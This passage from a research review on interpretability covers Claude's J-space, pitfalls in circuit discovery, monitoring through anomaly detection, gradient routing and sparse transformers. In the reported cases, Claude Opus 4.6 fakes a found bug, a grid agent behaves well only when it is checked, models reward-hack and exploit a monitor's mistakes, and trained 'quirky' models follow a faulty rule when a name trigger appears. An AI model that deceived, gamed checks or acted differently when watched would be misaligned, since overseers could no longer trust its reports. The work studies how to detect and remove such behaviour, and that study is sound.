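| Correct | 412 tokens | 76.6% |
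| Comparison for correct | 601 tokens | 67.0% |

The first pair of rows uses words for which the original guess agreed with the reasoning, and the second pair uses words for which it didn't. Wrong guesses lengthened the reasoning and correct ones shortened it. The guesses also changed how often the final answer was right.

The guess seems to return through attention to the question. When the model was about to write a word like "wait", its attention to the question was more than four times as high as at other points. Dang and colleagues also found that the model's internal states at the question's tokens were closely related to its direct answers.

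Late in a chain of thought, the guess and the reasoned answer are partly separable, because deleting the question weakens the guess but leaves the reasoned answer mostly intact. This works only because the model has already written out the information the reasoned answer depends on. At the start of the chain, deleting the question would remove both.

Several existing methods for shortening chains didn't achieve this separation. They cut the total length on the letter-counting task, but the reasoning was still 27% to 46% longer when the guess conflicted with it. The method with the smallest difference also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 63.3% to 50%.

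The guess may not be purely a bias, because R1's guesses were right for 56% of the letter counts. If the reasoning contains a mistake and the guess is right, a conflict between them is a good reason to check.

Direct and written reasoning may also use some of the same parts of the network. Chen, Plaat and van Stein recorded sparse autoencoder features while Pythia models solved GSM8K problems with written steps, then copied a small set of them into runs without steps. This made the answer significantly more probable in the model with 2.8 billion weights but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million. The larger model could apparently use these features even without writing out steps.

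### Deliberate and automatic processing in Claude

The division between fast guesses and slow reasoning resembles the two systems that some psychologists find in people. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a related division inside newer Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They compare it to global workspace theory, in which the brain processes most information automatically but makes a small part of that information available to many processes at once.

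To find such contents in Claude, they looked for directions in its internal state that dispose it to say particular words. Leaving out a normalisation step, the method computes

scores = U × J × h

where h is the state at a middle layer, J is the average effect of a small change in h on the model's final state, and U is the model's final readout. The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later tokens. A high score therefore means that the model is ready to use the word at some point, and not necessarily next. The researchers call the part of the state that consists of a few such directions the J-space. It typically holds about 25 active directions and never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the state.

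The model uses these directions in silent reasoning. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the J-space although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, these swaps produced the answer that fits the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

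Two further experiments compared this kind of reasoning with more automatic tasks that need the same information. In the first, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Results were similar for eight passages. The word for the language was in the J-space during all of these tasks, so its presence there doesn't show that the model is using it.

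The second experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. The researchers exchanged all numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | breaks lines at about the right width | no change |
| State the line width | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the width | F | S |

When the model was only continuing the text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, so the swap had nothing to change. The model still broke the lines in the right places, so it must have had some measure of the width. The width seems to enter the J-space only when the model has to report it or reason with it.

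The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say, and measured performance on 14 tasks. Performance hardly fell on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding an answer in a supplied text. On two-step questions, analogies, translation and writing sonnets, it fell well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. On GSM8K, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the text held intermediate results that would otherwise have had to be in the J-space.

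The study finds a separation, but the evidence for it is uneven. The suppression experiment shows only a single dissociation, and the damaged tasks may just be more fragile. The swaps are stronger evidence because they change one piece of information without making the task harder. It is also unclear which tasks count as automatic. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, but the model did badly on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, when the J-space was suppressed. The researchers say they can't predict which tasks will need it. If "automatic" just means "works without the J-space", the claim that automatic tasks work without it is true by definition.

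The two kinds of processing also share many components. The J-space is a set of directions that many heads and layers read from and write to. However, the researchers found that about 1% of the attention heads in the relevant layers specialise in passing its contents between tokens. Switching those heads off reduced the rate at which Claude could report a concept they had inserted from 54% to 9%, but changed its most likely next word at only 5% of positions. The researchers don't claim that the automatic processing consists of separate modules.

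The commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), is not a fully independent check on the work. They discussed the work with one of its authors over several rounds before it was finished, and it changed partly in response to their queries.

Claude's deliberate reasoning can be dishonest, while its automatic processing produces correct grammar. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, then inserted one and claimed to have found it. The word "fake" was prominent in the J-space as it did so. The J-space can evidently carry the intermediate steps of a deception as well as those of a correct answer.

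Gurnee and colleagues made such reports more honest by changing what the J-space contains. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had invented a bug, and asked it to write a progress report, this time without asking it to reflect. Training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had also become more active in the J-space. Suppressing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score.

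On a second test, where the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppression raised it only to 0.23. Suppression also made the original model more deceptive on this test, so the suppressed directions already contributed to its honesty before training.

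## What each answer implies for circuit-level interpretability

Researchers who trace circuits mostly want to describe how a network reaches its answers, repair its errors, monitor it while it runs, and give people reasons to trust it. How each of these tasks goes depends on whether the network has a separate shortcut, a correction layered on a shortcut, many partial rules, or a single mechanism that sometimes fails. Researchers rarely know in advance which of these a network has.

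### Circuits that leave out the errors

A common way to find a circuit is to collect prompts the model answers correctly, then remove every component it doesn't need to answer them. In the additive toy network, the sound part and the shortcut part can each answer agreement inputs correctly on its own, so this search may keep either one.

A circuit that keeps only the sound part omits the cause of the network's errors. This shows up on conflict inputs, which the circuit answers correctly but the network doesn't. A circuit that keeps only the shortcut gives the same answers as the network on both kinds of input, and only the scores differ. On a conflict input, the right answer trails by 3 in the circuit and by 1 in the network. Tests of faithfulness (how closely a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour) should therefore include conflict inputs and compare scores as well as answers.

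A circuit's high accuracy can be a warning sign. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports circuits that use about a third of an image classifier and reach 95% accuracy, compared with 78% for the whole classifier. Such circuits may show what the classifier is capable of, but they can't explain the errors that only the whole classifier makes.

In the layered toy network, the correction adds nothing on agreement inputs. A circuit traced only on those inputs would consist of the overlap detector, and a researcher might conclude that the network has no sound reasoning. If a network uses many partial rules, the circuit changes from one input to the next, so a circuit averaged over a dataset may not describe any single answer. If a network has a single unreliable mechanism, right and wrong answers come from the same circuit, so the researcher has to find a quantity inside it that differs between them,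 such as the weight an attention head gives to the right token.

Agreement on one input proves little in any of these cases. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a small circuit can match the model's output on one input by coincidence while computing a very different function. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter test: take a circuit found on one variant of a task and compare it, on a second variant, with a circuit found directly on that second variant. Faithfulness also varies by a median of 5.6 percentage points with the choice of test prompts, so a shortfall counts as a failure only if it is larger than this chance variation.

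A circuit can pass this test in one direction and fail in the other. This would happen in the layered toy network if the two variants were agreement and conflict inputs. The circuit for conflict inputs contains both the detector and the correction, so it also works on agreement inputs, but the circuit for agreement inputs lacks the correction and so fails on conflict inputs.

### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

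Even a circuit with the right components can mislead if researchers simplify what the components do. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. An attention head in the second layer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open so that the network can choose the right closing bracket. The head scores each token by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. The researchers simplified these vectors and checked how often the network's predictions stayed the same.

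A network simplified to the four directions in which its vectors varied most made almost all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was nearly always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably. The strongest directions seem to carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and new patterns require finer distinctions.

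Another simplification, making the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, had the opposite effect. The network became slightly more accurate on strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original got about 75% right. The original head sometimes ranked the right bracket first but also attended to others, so describing it as a head that finds the latest open bracket would leave out the reason it fails. This is a particular risk when a single mechanism causes the errors, because a simple description of the mechanism may cover only the cases where it works.

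Models trained on Java code showed similar gaps on other programming languages. Simplifying one attention head that copies earlier words left 75% of predictions about repeated words unchanged on Java, but as few as 61% on other languages. Deeper nesting caused no gap in code, perhaps because code written by people contains other cues to the correct bracket.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that computed one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only its two strongest directions preserved the easy feature perfectly but left accuracy on the hard one at chance. The hard feature needed at least four directions. If the easy feature were a shortcut and the hard one the sound rule, a researcher who kept only two directions would wrongly conclude that the network computed only the shortcut.

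### Looking at one component at a time

Judging a head by whether its attention pattern looks sensible is also risky. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on strings with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most second-layer heads didn't simply attend to the latest open bracket. Across 40 random starts, the average difference between two networks' attention patterns on one test string was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random.

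Attention can vary this much because the task doesn't require any particular pattern. A head can even attend evenly to all tokens, if the vectors it adds for an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel out. Only unmatched brackets then affect the total, and later parts of the network can compute the answer from that total. Wen and colleagues proved that such a network can handle strings of any length. When they forced networks to attend evenly, accuracy was above 99%.

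The researchers also proved that two networks can have any one weight matrix in common and still compute different functions. Neither proof rules out circuit analysis, which studies how components work together. The variety also depends on how much freedom the rest of the network has. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24.

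### Parts that compensate for one another

Removing a component tests its role more directly, but the other components may respond to the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers removed one attention layer from a language model during factual recall, another attention layer's effect grew. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for single heads in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of text. It compares the change in the correct token's logit with the removed head's direct contribution. If a head contributed 2 and the logit falls by only 0.8, the rest of the model has made up 1.2. The model showed such self-repair when many of the heads in later layers were removed, though the repair was usually incomplete. The same happened in models of other sizes and families.

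Compensation can hide a separate shortcut, because other components may keep producing the errors after an engineer deletes the shortcut. It can also make two processes look separate when one depends on the other. Suppose the layered toy network has a spare overlap detector that becomes active only when the main one is missing. Deleting the main detector then changes no answers, so the correction seems not to need information about overlap, even though it does. Deleting both detectors would show the dependence, so researchers should check which components change after a removal and then remove those too.

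*The Hydra Effect* also raises the question of whether the original component or its replacement is responsible for the output. The answer probably depends on what the researcher is trying to do. To explain a particular error, a researcher needs to find the component that was active when it happened, but a repair has to address both components.

### Choosing a repair

Deletion suits a separate shortcut, and other arrangements need other repairs.

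| Arrangement | Suitable repair | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate shortcut | Delete it, or strengthen the sound part | The deleted part may also serve other tasks |
| Correction layered on a shortcut | Strengthen the correction, or retrain on conflict inputs | Deleting the shortcut can disable the correction |
| Many partial rules | Train on inputs where the rules are missing or weak | Fixing one answer can upset others with a narrow lead |
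| Single unreliable mechanism | Extend its range, for example with sharper attention | Errors can remain on inputs that nobody tested |

SHIFT's removal of gender features from the job classifier is the best example of a successful deletion. However, deleting three heads of BERT's heuristic core destroyed most of the model's sound inference on swapped pairs. Strengthening components can work even when the cause of the errors hasn't been identified, as with RASteer on parentheses. Steering along a shared direction can have side effects, as the debiasing vector for syllogisms did in Qwen2.5-32B.

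An engineer who doesn't know which arrangement a network has could weaken the suspect part before deleting it. Halving the shortcut in the additive toy network raises the right answer's lead on conflict inputs from −1 to +0.5, while halving the detector in the layered one lowers it from +1 to +0.5. If weakening the suspect part makes the network do worse on conflict inputs, the sound reasoning probably uses that part. This test is only suggestive in a real network, because other parts may compensate.

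Side effects also depend on what the engineer deletes. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looked for separate processing of grammar and meaning in language models. When the study grouped existing neurons, the most selective units scored 0.33 for one function and 0.16 for the other. When it combined neurons into new directions, the scores rose to 0.94 and 0.66. An engineer may therefore be able to delete a direction with much smaller side effects than deleting a neuron would have. However, the same computation could have produced both kinds of selective direction, and the study didn't test sound and unsound reasoning.

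### Monitoring for a bad route

If bad reasoning takes its own route through a network, researchers can monitor for that route even when nobody can check the network's answer. One way to do this is mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano described in 2022. Researchers record a model's internal states on cases they trust, then flag new cases where the states look unusual, so they don't need to know the bad route in advance.

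Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They trained detectors to recognize normal internal states, using easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested the detectors on hard questions with 12 new names from each group. One typical detector measured how far a state was from the average normal state, giving more weight to directions in which normal states hardly vary.

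The table shows AUROC averaged over the detectors. Guessing would score 50%. A dash means the model hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently on that task.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Multiplication | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| Squaring | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 49.4% |
| Entailment | 73.6% | – |
| Sentiment | 48.8% | 52.8% |

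The best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect on arithmetic, but no detector worked for every model and task. Llama's detectors may have failed on populations partly because the correct answers were all "true" in the normal training examples and all "false" in the normal test examples, although Mistral's did well despite the same imbalance.

The detectors worked about equally well on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer and on those where it doesn't (76.3% and 76.8% for one Llama detector). A monitor for a bad route should behave this way, because the reasoning is unsound even when the answer is right. But a detector that only recognised the type of name would behave the same way. Mistral's results give some reason to suspect this, because it never learned the faulty rule for modular addition and the detectors still averaged 87.8% on it.

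These models are also an easy case, because the researchers trained them to have two ways of answering. In a layered network, the shortcut is active during correct reasoning too, so a monitor would have to check whether the correction is strong enough to override it. In a network made of partial rules, a monitor could check how many rules support the answer or how narrowly it beats the alternatives.

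If a single mechanism produces both good and bad reasoning, there is no separate bad circuit to watch for, so a monitor must check whether the input is within the range where the mechanism works. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism for which this check would be easy. The paper's OpenAI model closes a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. One attention head gives nearly equal attention to every token, so in effect it computes the share of tokens that are opening brackets. A second head compares this share with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the share is higher.

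In a long list, the brackets make up a smaller share of the tokens, so the value drops and the model eventually closes a nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that these errors tracked the value exactly, so a monitor could read the value and warn when it neared the threshold.

Nobody has found such a number for reasoning in large models. The error signatures that Zhao and colleagues found in attribution graphs differ between tasks, but their plot of the graph statistics has a region with only correct steps. A monitor could accept steps in that region and send the rest for checking, although a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence that accepting them is safe.

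### Grounds for trusting a network

If errors could come only from a separate shortcut, finding no component that pushes towards wrong answers would be good evidence that a network reasons soundly. It is hardly evidence at all if the mechanism that produces right answers can also produce wrong ones. In the list-closing circuit, for example, both heads are useful, but the model still makes errors on long lists.

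To trust such a mechanism, people need to know the range of inputs on which it works and the most errors to expect within that range. Suppose that the threshold in the list circuit is 0.1. A flat list with one opening bracket among *n* tokens gives a value of 1/*n*, which is below the threshold only when *n* is more than 10. A nested list with two opening brackets gives 2/*n*, which is above the threshold only when *n* is less than 20. The circuit therefore handles both kinds of list correctly when there are between 11 and 19 tokens. (The real circuit is more complicated, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

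By the same reasoning, a stray opening bracket before the list should cause errors. Gao and colleagues added one in a code comment, and the model closed a flat list with two brackets instead of one. They also found that long lists cause the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

Wen and colleagues prove a more general condition for their bracket networks. To be right at every length, a network of this kind must cancel each matched pair of brackets exactly. For nearly perfect predictions on strings of length N, whatever remains of a pair must satisfy

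remainder ≤ (C/N) × signal

where C is a constant and the signal is roughly the total effect of the brackets that matter. Suppose that each pair leaves a remainder of 0.01, always in the same direction, and that the signal is 1. The training strings had fewer than 28 tokens, so at most 13 pairs, and the remainders add up to 0.13. In a string of 500 tokens, 250 pairs would add up to 2.5 and swamp the signal.

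A researcher could therefore estimate the network's range from its remainders without testing long strings. In the experiments, networks with larger remainders did worse on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, and a training penalty that reduced the remainders improved accuracy. The proof covers only two-layer networks with a very simple first layer, so it doesn't apply to a language model.

Testing alone can also put an upper bound on the error rate. If a network makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its error rate on inputs of the same kind is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For the flip-flop networks, 26,508 reads without an error would give a bound of about 0.01% if the reads were independent. But that bound applies only to strings like those in the test, not to the rare strings on which the networks failed.

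A failed search for bad components isn't enough for the other arrangements either. After deleting a separate shortcut, researchers have to show that the network gets conflict inputs right and that nothing has replaced the shortcut. They have to show that a layered correction works on every kind of input where its shortcut fails, and that partial rules cover the whole intended range with some margin.

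Comparing circuits across datasets can help with this. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) identifies two warning signs when the data change. The circuit for one answer may change (circuit drift), or the circuits for different answers may become too similar (circuit entanglement). But a circuit can stay the same and still give the wrong answer, as the list-closing circuit can when a list gets longer. Stability guarantees like those in *Certified Circuits* therefore don't limit how often the network itself makes errors.

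### Routing what a network learns

Because separate parts are hard to find after training, some researchers try to create them during training. In ordinary training, each example can adjust every weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead choose which region of the network each example can adjust. They multiply the training signal that flows back through chosen units by a number that depends on the example, usually 0 or 1. The whole network still produces the answers. After training, an engineer can delete a region and whatever it has learned.

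They tried this on a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. They added extra neurons, routed words from those stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed more of the ability than training a model without the labelled stories. The researchers attribute this to absorption, in which the extra neurons learn from labelled stories and then also help to predict unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network learns less of the same ability. The method also made predictions worse on all other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of routed data.

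In a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, the separation was incomplete. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss by 1.69 on texts about dangerous biology, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. To see whether the ability would return, the researchers then trained the model briefly on ordinary text, followed by two of the biology texts. Loss was still 0.182 higher than originally on the biology texts, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The lasting damage was therefore greater on the biology texts, but the model had clearly come to rely on the deleted neurons for ordinary text too.

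Another experiment comes closer to separating good behaviour from bad. An agent in a small grid could reach either a diamond or a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to reach only the diamond. They could check which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could detect which squares they would check. Ordinary training produced an agent that avoided the ghost only when someone would check. Gradient routing trained one module on checked diamond episodes and another on checked ghost episodes. Using the diamond module alone, the agent performed as well as agents trained with other methods, with about a sixth as many checks.

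*Memorization Sinks* (2025) used a similar method to keep repeated passages in their own neurons. The resulting language model was worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed those neurons, and removing them did more harm the longer training went on. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) changes the method to deal with such problems. It blocks updates to the weights themselves, which disturbs the rest of training less than blocking the signal through neurons. During training on examples of what the model should keep, it also sets the removable weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.

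*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the intended task. It trains two adapters (small sets of added weights) and later removes one. Hacks that a monitor detects train only the removable adapter, but those it misses still get a high reward and train both. Honest attempts also train both, so removing the adapter can delete useful skills, and sometimes the hacking remains. Reducing the reward for detected hacks instead can teach the model to exploit the monitor's mistakes.

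A similar problem would probably be worse for a shortcut like word overlap. Gradient routing separates abilities by the examples that train them, but most entailment pairs with shared words train both the shortcut and the sound rule. An engineer could reserve a region of the network for the rare pairs where the shortcut and the rule give different answers, but the other pairs would still train both.

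### Networks with very few connections

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers don't require anyone to label examples. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many different functions.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that did it well when everything else in the model was replaced with average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss, and deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

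One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In this circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can understand a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

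Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. Larger sparse models are more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They also trained sparse models to imitate an ordinary one, layer by layer, and used the sparse models' circuits to change the ordinary model's behaviour. Altering a sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark, single or double, made the ordinary model much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second, similar test had a weaker effect.

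Sparse training separates one task from another, but that doesn't mean it separates good from bad reasoning within a task. For example, the list-closing circuit comes from a sparse model and still fails on long lists. The circuit was simple enough for the researchers to predict this failure.

### Whether useful reasoning needs shared parts

The case for building separation into a network is that engineers can then delete or monitor a region without having to search for it afterwards. Because of absorption, they may also need labels for only some of the relevant data.

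The main objection is that good reasoning may need the same parts as the reasoning an engineer wants to remove. Cloud and colleagues note that biological weapons require much of the same knowledge as the rest of biology. They concede that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge, and claim only that routing could make the trade-off more efficient. Gao and colleagues found that circuits for more complex tasks still spread concepts over several neurons that also have other uses, and suggest that a small amount of sharing may help the model.

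Training could also deliberately keep some weights shared. *CORTEX* (2026) divides an ordinary model's weights into shared and specialised groups according to how strongly each domain of knowledge affects them during training. It reports that this improves predictions, so some specialisation need not reduce a model's ability. But its groups separate domains of knowledge, so sound and unsound reasoning about the same domain could use the same group.

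The equivalent for word overlap would be to share the attention heads that match repeated words and separate only the step from "the words match" to "the first sentence entails the second". None of these training studies tried this.
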